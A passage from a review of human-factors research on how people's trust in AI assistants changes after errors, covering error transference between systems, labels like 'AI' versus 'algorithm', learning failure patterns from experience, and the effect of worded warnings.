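Longoni and colleagues call the effect *algorithmic transference*. They attribute it to people seeing algorithms as more alike than they see other people, much as members of a social group tend to think outsiders are all the same. In Study 2, they asked 502 participants how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work in different states were likely to be. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. Locus accounted for almost none of it (−0.01), although participants did see the algorithm's decision as more internally caused than the person's. Knowing more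 about AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference.

It makes sense that similarity mattered and locus didn't, because a fault inside Michigan's algorithm is a reason to worry about Arkansas's only if the two work similarly. But the study was a weak test of locus. Longoni and colleagues asked participants whether the algorithm or person had *carried out the task* for internal or external reasons, such as "intrinsic motivation", rather than why the calculations were wrong. They also didn't measure stability, so a belief in lasting causes could still have contributed.

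Study 3 tested the similarity explanation more directly by changing how similar the systems seemed. Some of its 403 participants also read that different states rely on different contractors, whose algorithms "share very few similarities". This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not reliably different from the rating for a person. This information is a form of error framing because it limits the scope of a failure without denying that it happened.

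It also helps answer an objection to the news-story studies. In Studies 1a to 1c, every group read about a failure, so participants may have thought algorithms were bad at this work from the start. If so, the gap should have remained despite the note, but it disappeared. A limitation that is harder to address is that the failing algorithm in Studies 2 and 3 had got *most* of its calculations wrong, which is a much stronger reason for suspicion than one error.

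In another of the studies, this suspicion affected parents' willingness to apply for family benefits. If their own state used the same kind of decision-maker, they were less inclined to apply after reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan than after reading about a failed official there. But when participants read that an algorithm in a second state would only assist a person who made the final decision, they expected no more errors than from a person working alone.

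All of this evidence is about how people generalise from one system to another, so it doesn't show what a user thinks of an assistant's recipes after it gets a date wrong. It is relevant when that user is deciding whether another assistant would do any better. Longoni and colleagues regard transference between government systems as largely unwarranted, since separate contractors and agencies build them. Transference is more reasonable for language models, because Kim and colleagues found that different models give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

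*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in different settings, which again found that people generalise AI errors to other systems more widely than they generalise comparable human errors. The effect appeared to come from a belief that AI is inflexible and doesn't learn from its mistakes. This explanation is compatible with Longoni and colleagues' and seems to depend on it. A system that can't learn will keep making the same error, but that gives people no reason to suspect a second system unless they think both have the same defect. Perhaps they think of "AI" as a single, unchanging thing.

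### The name on the system

If the belief that a system is rigid matters, people should forgive it more readily when they think it can learn. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, tested this with a single error. Their 286 participants forecast the grades of 12 students, one per round, with the help of a computer's forecast. Half read that this forecast came from an "AI" system and half from an "algorithmic" one. Both groups saw the same forecasts, which were almost perfect for five rounds, wrong by over 20% in the sixth, and almost perfect afterwards.

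After the bad forecast, people's confidence in the system averaged 67.14 out of 100 if they thought it was AI and 57.11 if they thought it was algorithmic. Confidence then recovered by about 2.4 points a round for the "AI" and 1.6 for the "algorithm". Participants also rated the algorithmic system as more likely to make a similar error again, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and this expectation accounted for part of their lower satisfaction with it. The label made no clear difference to how much control they thought the system had over the cause of the error.

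Each label in the experiment came with a description, so the study is less about wording than its title suggests. The descriptions presented the AI as self-learning and the algorithm as rule-based, which made it reasonable for participants to expect the algorithm to repeat its error. The result shows that people forgive more when they think a system learns, but not whether the word "AI" alone would have the same effect.

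Candrian and Scherer measured stability by asking how likely a similar error was to happen again, but in Weiner's theory a stable cause produces this expectation. The study links expecting a repeat to lower satisfaction, but doesn't separately test whether beliefs about the cause lead people to expect one. The analysis also explained satisfaction, not the ten-point gap in trust.

The gap was smaller when Candrian and Scherer repeated the experiment with financial forecasts. For share prices, it was seven points in the second study and between four and five in the third. For cryptocurrencies, which participants had read were much harder to predict, it was two points and not statistically significant. They conclude that a difficult task removes the advantage of being called AI, because people blame the task. That is plausible, but the gaps for shares and cryptocurrencies did not differ significantly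 for trust (p = 0.122), though they did for satisfaction.

Longoni and colleagues' stories mostly used the word "algorithm". If people think self-learning systems are less likely to repeat an error, the same stories about "an AI that learns from its mistakes" might produce less transference. However, Dai and colleagues' participants still thought AI was worse at learning than people are. The two results are consistent if people rank learning programs above rule-based ones but below humans.

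People don't always ask why an error happened, and attribution theory applies only when they do. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, argue that minor errors seem normal when a conversational agent appears humanlike, because humans make mistakes. In two experiments, people who saw the agent as more humanlike found the situation more normal after an error, made less effort to find the cause, and stayed more satisfied with the service.

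Brendel and colleagues recommend humanlike design for agents that are likely to make errors, such as those that run on language models. This makes sense for a company that wants satisfied customers, but it could worsen users' calibration. A user who dismisses a humanlike agent's wrong date as a slip anyone might make may see no reason to check the next date. The experiments measured satisfaction, not whether people caught later errors, so the size of this effect is unknown.

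### From one question to the next

A user who wonders what a wrong answer means has to decide which other answers to doubt. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people treat an AI like a person taking an exam, assuming that it has a single level of ability and that the same problems are harder for everyone.

Under this model, failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose a strong student gets 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 50% and 10% right. If a teacher finds an unsigned wrong answer to an easy problem and has no other clue to which of them wrote it, the odds are 5 to 1 that it was the weak student (failure rates of 50% and 10%). For a hard problem, the odds are only 1.8 to 1 (90% and 50%). A right answer is stronger evidence of high ability when the problem is hard.

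This is sound reasoning about students. The mistake, according to Dreyfuss and Raux, is to use human difficulty when judging a machine. They call it *human projection* and write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

At λ = 0, a person correctly judges which tasks are hard for the machine, and at λ = 1, they assume that exactly the same tasks are hard for the machine as for people.

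To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed an AI whose errors were unrelated to how hard people find a problem. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right and did about as well on the problems that most people fail as on those that nearly everyone solves. But participants, on average, gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they trusted it too much on the easy ones and too little on the hard ones.

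Dreyfuss and Raux then showed each person one of ChatGPT's answers, marked right or wrong, and asked again about its chances on a different, hard problem. A failure lowered people's estimates more if the failed problem was easy for humans. The drop was 0.076 points smaller for each extra percentage point of people who got the problem wrong. The easy and hard problems in the test differed by about 68 points on this measure, so failing an easy problem lowered estimates by roughly 5 points more than failing a hard one. Difficulty had a larger effect after a success. The rise in estimates was 0.164 points larger for each extra percentage point of people who got the problem wrong, and solving a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

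The effect is modest, at five points out of 100, and whether people infer too much from an error depends on the AI system. If a current assistant's errors do fall mainly on problems that people find hard, then a failure on an easy problem is alarming, and projection is more reasonable than biased.

The effect was larger when the errors looked absurd. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a parenting chatbot that matches each question to answers humans have checked. When Dewey fails, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

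In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for one group and unreasonable ones for the other. Separate raters had judged the two sets equally useless. Unreasonable errors reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, 39% of the group that saw unreasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% respectively used the chatbot. These are only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is the more reliable result.

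Parents who saw the baby food answer probably drew a conclusion about what caused it. Someone who confuses installing a car seat with buying one has misread the question, which anyone might do once. Confusing a car seat with baby food suggests that the system doesn't understand questions at all, a cause that would be both stable and global. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this inference mistaken, because Dewey matches texts by a similarity score that differs from human judgements of similarity, and most of its answers are useful.

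Under the exam model, an AI has one general ability, so an error anywhere lowers trust everywhere, and trust can't follow a failure pattern. There is some evidence that people think this way. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence against it. Users of B who reason this way would doubt its recipes too after seeing it get a date wrong. Their average trust might end up about right, but its resolution would stay poor.

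Making the AI seem less human may weaken the habit. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to an AI or to humans and saw the results. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard problems right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 55% of people settled on this policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything. The black-box group also had a lower opinion of the AI overall, which would by itself discourage using it for everything. But their opinions of it on easy and hard problems were also less closely related, as one would expect if they had stopped treating its ability as a single general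 skill.

### When difficulty made no clear difference

Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest that people would be especially reluctant to use a tool that fails at simple tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this with money at stake and found no clear evidence of this reluctance (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026).

Their 577 American participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves, for a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price for each task, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the drawn price rather than their bid. This removes any reason to bid more or less than the chance is worth, which for someone who cares only about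 the average payoff is 50 cents times the probability of success.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. By the formula, these bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although people had just watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Bids may have been low overall because people were cautious or doubted their own instructions. It is more surprising that bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, when the success rates people saw should have produced a drop of 20 cents.

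Bids depended little on which diagrams the tool had failed on. They averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.161). The experiment could still have missed a real effect. Anthis and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and the margin of error allows for one of about 3. Two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so failing on simple diagrams rather than complex ones could matter about as much as two extra errors.

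The design itself may explain much of the conflict. Dreyfuss and Raux showed people one mathematics answer at a time. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the same ten tasks, so a tool that failed on simple diagrams had also *succeeded* on complex ones. The exam model treats those successes as impressive. With the two students from before, suppose the teacher sees one easy and one hard answer by the same student, and just one is right:

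- If the easy answer is wrong and the hard one right, the probability is 10% × 50% = 5% for the strong student and 50% × 10% = 5% for the weak one.
- If the hard answer is wrong and the easy one right, it is 50% × 90% = 45% for the strong student and 90% × 50% = 45% for the weak one.

Either way, the teacher learns nothing about which student it was. Failing the easy question counts more against the student, but passing the hard one counts more in their favor, and the two effects cancel exactly. This holds generally in the Rasch model, the simplest standard model of test scores, where the estimate of ability depends only on how many of a fixed set of questions were answered correctly. Someone who assumed that questions are as difficult for the tool as for people could therefore bid the same in both conditions.

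If this is right, difficulty should matter again when people see a failure without a success to offset it. Candrian and Scherer's financial study comes close to testing this, since each participant forecast only shares or only cryptocurrencies. Trust after the bad forecast was 63.24 in the easier task and 66.58 in the harder one. The difference was significant and in the direction Dreyfuss and Raux would predict, but the underlying price data also differed between the tasks.

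The findings may also disagree partly because of what the researchers measured. Anthis and colleagues asked participants before and after the task how useful they expected AI to be, and failures on simple diagrams did lower these expectations more (p = 0.036). Beliefs may have shifted a little without changing what people would pay. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because Dewey's unreasonable errors changed both what parents believed and which link they chose.

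Anthis and colleagues offer an explanation that distinguishes the *alignment* of a tool's failures with users' expectations from the *clarity* with which users can see where it fails. People readily rely on a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, because its limits are obvious. In the experiment, participants could notice "it fails on the simple ones" about as easily as "it fails on the complex ones", so both groups could see clearly where the tool failed. A wrong answer about baby food doesn't give parents this clarity, since they can't tell what sort of question will produce the next error. On this account, people mind unpredictable errors more than odd ones. Anthis and colleagues propose to test this explanation by making the pattern harder to spot, or by telling some participants what the pattern is.

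Familiarity with AI may also affect what people infer from its errors. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five failures on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on complex ones. Participants who read or watched more about AI showed no such difference. They may already have heard that these systems fail at simple things, such as counting the letters in a word, and so learned less from seeing it happen. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis after the experiment, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

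Average bids also don't measure resolution. People who understood that the tool fails on simple diagrams could bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, and still have the same average bid as people who noticed no pattern.

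## Can users learn an AI's failure pattern by using it?

People who use an assistant every day see many errors. If B's users could notice on their own that it gets dates wrong, it would matter little whether its maker called the errors isolated or systematic.

To learn that an AI is weak on dates, a user has to find out which answers were wrong and see enough wrong dates to tell a weakness from bad luck. They also have to recognize the next question of that kind before they rely on the answer. This is easy with dates, since anyone can see when a question asks for one. It was much harder with Google's AI Overviews, which failed on questions that few serious web pages had addressed.

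### Finding out which answers were wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice even when an AI is consistently wrong. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group, and students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

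So students did adjust, but most still followed an advisor they rated as often wrong. This was partly because they had been unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students had learned something from experience about how often the advisor was wrong but little about why, since they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

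When the researchers withheld the correct answers, people no longer adjusted to the model. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The model's arguments didn't reveal whether it was right either. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, it persuaded 82% of students when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that chance could explain.

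B's failure pattern should be harder to notice than that of an assistant that is always wrong, because B is right 90% of the time. Its users also rarely get prompt feedback. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical and political questions never get a settled answer.

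Records of real conversations suggest that users rarely react to failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It identified a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of noticing. Some of these users may have noticed anyway, since someone who spots a wrong date and closes the window also gives no sign, and in most of the conversations the user wrote only one message. In longer conversations, the figure was 50%.

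Potts and Sudhof also had newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and most failures still counted as invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so we can't tell from this result what users of newer models notice.

### Seeing enough errors of one kind

Better models also give users fewer errors to learn from. Suppose B's user asks ten questions a week, one of them about a date, and checks one answer in ten at random. They will catch a wrong date about once every 14 weeks (1 × 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.073 a week). By then the company may have replaced the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats such updates as a design problem, because people learn how competent a system is over many interactions and an update can contradict what they learned.

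A user who already suspects that the assistant gets dates wrong doesn't need many errors to learn the pattern. If they start out thinking the assistant is equally likely to be A or B, two wrong dates out of two raise the probability of B to 98%. A user without that suspicion has to notice that the errors have dates in common, when the two questions might also both be about France, very short, and asked late at night.

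### Recognising the next question

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) examined which cues people pick up. Their 45 participants worked through 16 passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. For each sentence, they could accept the machine translation or give up points for a professional one. A separate program then tried to answer a question using the resulting text, and participants scored only if it answered correctly.

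With practice, participants got better at paying only for the sentences that needed it. They learned fastest from translations that sounded incomplete or unnatural, and from noisy or ambiguous speech. They learned much less from the topic, although the machine translated science better than sport. Participants knew every passage would be about one or the other, but the passages weren't labelled, and Han and colleagues suspect that people had trouble telling them apart. This result is tentative because there were only 16 passages, and most of the faulty ones were about sport.

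The cues that worked were mostly in the machine's output. Such cues are of little use with B, because a wrong year looks just like a right one. Participants with only basic French did not improve. With experience, they tended to request more professional translations to be safe, but they did not become more selective.

People also have trouble applying what they learn from one question to another. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Vafa and colleagues, who asked people to guess performance on one task from performance on another. People predicted human performance well but language model performance poorly. Knowing the pattern doesn't entirely solve this problem, since Stringham and colleagues found that matching questions to a failure description is difficult.

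### When distrust spreads

Errors of one kind can lower trust in other answers even when people get immediate feedback and see each question's type. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was higher when it was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, with stated confidence of at least 70%.

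Afterwards this group bet about 5 cents a question and made correct judgements 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that never saw the five errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. A single wrong answer had no clear effect, and showing more than five did not lower bets further. People who had seen five bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it, compared with 6.6 and 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. By the end, the two groups were almost equally good at judging the AI's answers (90% and 92%), but the group that had seen the errors was still betting less.

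Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets to measure trust. But participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a small bet shows that they were unsure whether to believe the AI, which isn't quite the same as distrusting it.

In another version, the researchers labelled each question as trivia or mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants distinguished between the two types, but their bets still fell more than half as much on questions where the AI was as reliable as before.

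This spillover is a failure of resolution, and it can cancel out the benefit of noticing a pattern. Suppose a user gives each of B's answers a 90% chance of being right. A run of wrong dates then lowers this to 70% for dates. If their trust in other answers falls in the same proportion as the bets did, it drops to about 79%. B gets 27% of dates and 97% of other questions right, so the user still trusts the dates far too much and now trusts everything else too little. Their Brier score is 0.094, slightly worse than the 0.090 before they noticed the pattern. If their trust had fallen only for dates, the score would have improved to 0.069.

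Some spillover between topics is reasonable at first, because a run of errors in mathematics could mean that the whole system is poor. But it persists even when people have plenty of evidence about each topic. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 203 people estimated how an AI or another person would score on 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, spread evenly over four labelled topics. Two thirds saw the actual score after each set. After the first round of four sets, estimates for the less accurate AI fell by similar amounts in every topic, even though they were already too low for mathematics and video games. By the fourth round, the estimates differed by topic but were still clustered around the AI's overall average. More practice might not have helped much, because people made most of their adjustment to the AI's general level in the first four to six sets.

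### A weakness in one task can raise reliance in another

In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people play a farmer who predicts how much water two fictional crops need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants got a useful hint about which factors mattered for the easy crop, but had to work out their own rule for the hard one. They studied 20 past rounds that showed the AI's errors on each crop, and made ten practice predictions with feedback. In ten paid rounds, they then chose for each crop whether to use their own forecast or the AI's.

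The AI either made the best possible forecasts for both crops or had a large systematic error on one of them. Under *choice independence*, a person's decision to let the AI forecast one crop shouldn't depend on how well it forecasts the other. The table shows how often people let the AI forecast a crop for which its forecasts were the best possible.

| Crop | Random variation in water needs | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
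|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% |

The AI's failures on the hard crop reduced reliance on it for the easy crop by 11 percentage points in both settings. For the hard crop, the five-point fall could be due to chance, but the 11-point rise was statistically significant, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps the AI's poor forecasts for the easy crop made its good ones for the hard crop stand out, since participants in that condition also reported more confidence in the hard-crop forecasts.

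Participants still learned a good deal about the pattern. Among those who could beat the flawed AI on the easy crop, only 10–20% relied on it there. Participants' judgments of the AI may also have carried over between these tasks more than they would between, say, dates and recipes. Both tasks were about watering crops, so people could reasonably have thought that the AI's skill at one was evidence of its skill at the other.

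### One error at the wrong moment

General trust can also depend on when an error happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified as harmful or harmless. Participants imagined they were either assessing military threats or protecting children on social media. The AI raised one severe or minor false alarm at the start, at the end or at a random point, except in the control groups, where it made no errors. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

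Trust averaged 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a minor one did, although the AI got 13 of 14 images right in both cases. The clear differences between individual conditions were all in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. No difference was significant in the social media setting, but each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people.

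It makes sense to be more careful with a system whose errors are serious, even if they are rare. The effect of timing is harder to justify. An error in the last image is no stronger evidence about the AI's accuracy than the same error in the first, unless the AI is getting worse. Early errors gave people time to change their minds, and one participant in the social media setting went from calling the AI a "bad AI tool" to a "surprisingly really good AI tool". Trust changed even though nobody could have learned a failure pattern, since Freel and colleagues showed each person at most one error.

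### Learning to correct a confidence score

People can learn much more precisely than this. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can correct for an AI whose stated confidence is misleading. In each of 50 trials, participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots. They saw which colour the AI judged most numerous and its stated confidence, said whether they thought it was right, and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue to whether it was right. The AI was right half the time for all 200 participants, but its confidence was accurate, too high, too low or reversed (higher when it was wrong), depending on the group.

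| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Someone who used the confidence scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Li and Steyvers model the learning with a formula that separates general trust from sensitivity to the cue:

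log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Changing b shifts trust in every answer, while w controls how strongly trust depends on the stated confidence. After each trial, b and w change according to the gap between v and the outcome.

In the group whose AI was overconfident, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. According to the formula, these people at first gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it stated 50% confidence, and about an 80% chance when it stated 80%. By the end, the first figure had fallen to 13% and the second had risen to 88%, whereas a general loss of trust would have lowered both.

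The reversed scores were harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants who saw them still correctly judged no more than 60% of answers, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. These participants' estimated w was close to zero, so they had stopped believing the scores but had not learned to reverse them.

These were very favourable conditions for learning. Li and Steyvers deliberately made the AI's confidence very different for right and wrong answers, and they note that delayed or missing feedback would make the task harder. Participants also saw about 25 errors in around nine minutes, while B's user, who catches a wrong date every 14 weeks, would need more than six years to see as many. Li and Steyvers tested people in a single session, so nobody knows how long the learning lasts.

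### When experience is enough

Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct for overconfidence, while Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants mostly became warier, probably because the tasks gave them different patterns to learn. In the dot task, the same rule linked confidence to correctness throughout. In the main betting game, the rule worked for ten questions, failed for five and then worked again. Participants couldn't tell when it might next fail, so they could protect themselves only by betting less on everything.

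But the trivia experiments show that a visible cue and prompt feedback don't guarantee good resolution. It seems to help if people already expect the cue to matter. Most people assume that a confident answer is more likely to be right, so they only have to learn how much more likely. They don't expect an AI's ability to vary greatly between topics, and the reversed scores show how slowly some people give up a wrong expectation.

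Of the ordinary uses of AI, programming probably comes closest to giving users what they need to learn its failure pattern. Code that doesn't run produces an error message within seconds, and a programmer who keeps getting errors with one software library can tell when the next request involves it. Someone who asks the same assistant about medieval history may never discover any of its wrong answers. Potts and Sudhof found that, of the ten most common uses, software development was the most strongly associated with failures that users openly pointed out.

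## Does the wording of a warning change trust and reliance?

Users who can't learn an assistant's failure pattern from experience depend on what other people tell them about its errors. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by giving everyone an assistant that makes the same errors, telling half the users that the errors are occasional and half that they are systematic, and comparing how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. None of the experiments below did exactly this. The closest ones either worded the same error rate in two ways or tested a *general warning*, a statement that the system can be wrong, without details of where or when.

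### One error rate, two wordings

Levin and colleagues (1988) found that people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a "50% success rate" than when they read "50% failure rate". In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether the wording of an AI's error rate has a similar effect.

In the first experiment, 175 university students played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture showed dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient was ill. For the first 60 pictures, students also saw a label, "positive" or "negative", that supposedly came from an AI. The label was wrong for all ten pictures in which 40% of the cells were dark and right for the other 50, so the AI's errors were completely systematic. The students then classified 25 more pictures without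 the AI.

Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, which Vicente and Matute rounded to simplify the message.

| What students read | Wrong labels they followed | Errors on the same kind of picture without the AI | AI error rate they estimated at the end |
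|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude in their abstract that emphasising the risk of error protected people more than emphasising accuracy did. The averages in the table fit this conclusion, but the statistical support is weaker than the abstract suggests. They compared the groups on the first five pictures that the AI got wrong, on the next five, and on five of the same kind that students saw without the AI. The only reliable difference was on the second set of five, where the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group that had read nothing (p = 0.022). The groups that read the two wordings did not differ reliably on those pictures (p = 0.997).

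The p-value is so close to 1 partly because it was corrected for comparing many pairs of results at once. Without the correction it would be about 0.42, which is still far from significant. Across all ten pictures, the gap between the two wordings was 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", but it was too small to rule out a useful difference.

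It is even uncertain whether giving a figure helps at all. Students made more errors when dark cells indicated disease than when light cells did. After Vicente and Matute accounted for this, the overall difference between the three groups during the AI-assisted phase was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

More surprisingly, the students who had read nothing estimated the AI's error rate fairly well, and better than the others did, yet they followed the most wrong labels. This is the same gap between average trust and resolution as in a user who trusts all of B's answers equally.

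No group read anything about the pattern of errors. Both "20% wrong" and "80% correct" would be just as true of an AI that failed on a random fifth of the pictures. They give the rate of errors but not their scope or cause, so the comparison can't show how people respond when they learn that errors are systematic.

Vicente and Matute describe earlier comparisons of the same two wordings, which had conflicting results. Lacson and colleagues (2005) had people look for a target letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid, and people used the aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020 and 2023) used the Desert Survival Problem, an exercise about which objects would be most useful to someone stranded in a desert. Participants who read either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its suggestions than those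 who read none, but it made no difference which figure they read.

Vicente and Matute's averages look more like Kim and Song's results, because both groups that read a figure followed fewer wrong labels than the group that didn't. Perhaps people start out assuming that an AI hardly ever fails, and a figure in either wording corrects them. If so, companies that want users to be careful should worry more about whether to print a figure than about whether to word it as "20% wrong" or "80% correct".

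### A warning without a number

Most companies don't state an error rate. Vicente and Matute's second experiment, with 198 people, tested a warning closer to the notices that chatbots display. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. This time the AI was wrong about every picture with 60% dark cells.

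People who read the warning followed about 17% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. Without the AI, the two groups got about 14% and 28% of the same kind of picture wrong, respectively. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.005). People who read the warning were also more likely to report noticing errors (93% against 82%), though their estimates of the error rate were not reliably higher.

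Vicente and Matute then repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that got no AI help. The warning had a much smaller effect this time. People followed 32% of the wrong labels if they had read it and 35% if they hadn't. The group without AI help got only 4% of the same pictures wrong, so nearly everyone could have seen that the labels were wrong by looking at the cells.

Once the AI was off, people who had read the warning made errors on 15% of these pictures, people who hadn't read it on 24%, and people who had never had AI help on 6%. The difference between the two groups that had used the AI, which is the comparison that matters for the warning's effect, was not significant. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's errors as their own, because the group without a warning did significantly worse than the group that had never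 had AI help, while the group with the warning did not.

The warning lowered the share of wrong labels that people followed by about 12 percentage points in one experiment and 3 in the other. Chance could explain this difference, so the two experiments may not conflict. Combining the results gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7. A general warning therefore probably helped in this task, but people who read it still did far worse than people without an AI.

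The warning did not reliably change how people in either experiment classified new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. It also left stated trust almost unchanged. In the third experiment, trust in medical AI averaged 6.24 out of 9 with the warning and 6.31 without it. The trust question was about medical AI in general, so people might have changed their minds about this particular system without changing their answer.

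The word "biased" in the warning suggests systematic error, but the same sentence also mentioned wrong recommendations in general. No group read a version without "biased", so we can't tell whether that word contributed to the effect.

In an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024), which Vicente and Matute also describe, people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias, and the warning could outweigh what they saw of the model's performance. This suggests that a false warning can do harm. The case resembles telling A's users that dates are the problem. However, bias here means unfairness toward some group, so people may have objected on moral grounds rather than because they expected more errors.

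### Warnings beside a language model's answers

The tissue pictures made errors easy to count, but the advice that came with them was a single word. Language models usually give reasons with their advice, which can make a wrong answer persuasive. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer with 400 American crowdworkers, using advice of this kind written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

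Each person answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two glass jars. They answered alone, then saw the model's advice and answered again, with a small bonus for good answers. For the logic questions, the researchers supplied right and wrong advice equally often. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the model might lack full information about the user's context.

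Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. They called advice helpful if following it would improve that answer and unhelpful if it wouldn't, and they measured how well people told the two apart with a ratio:

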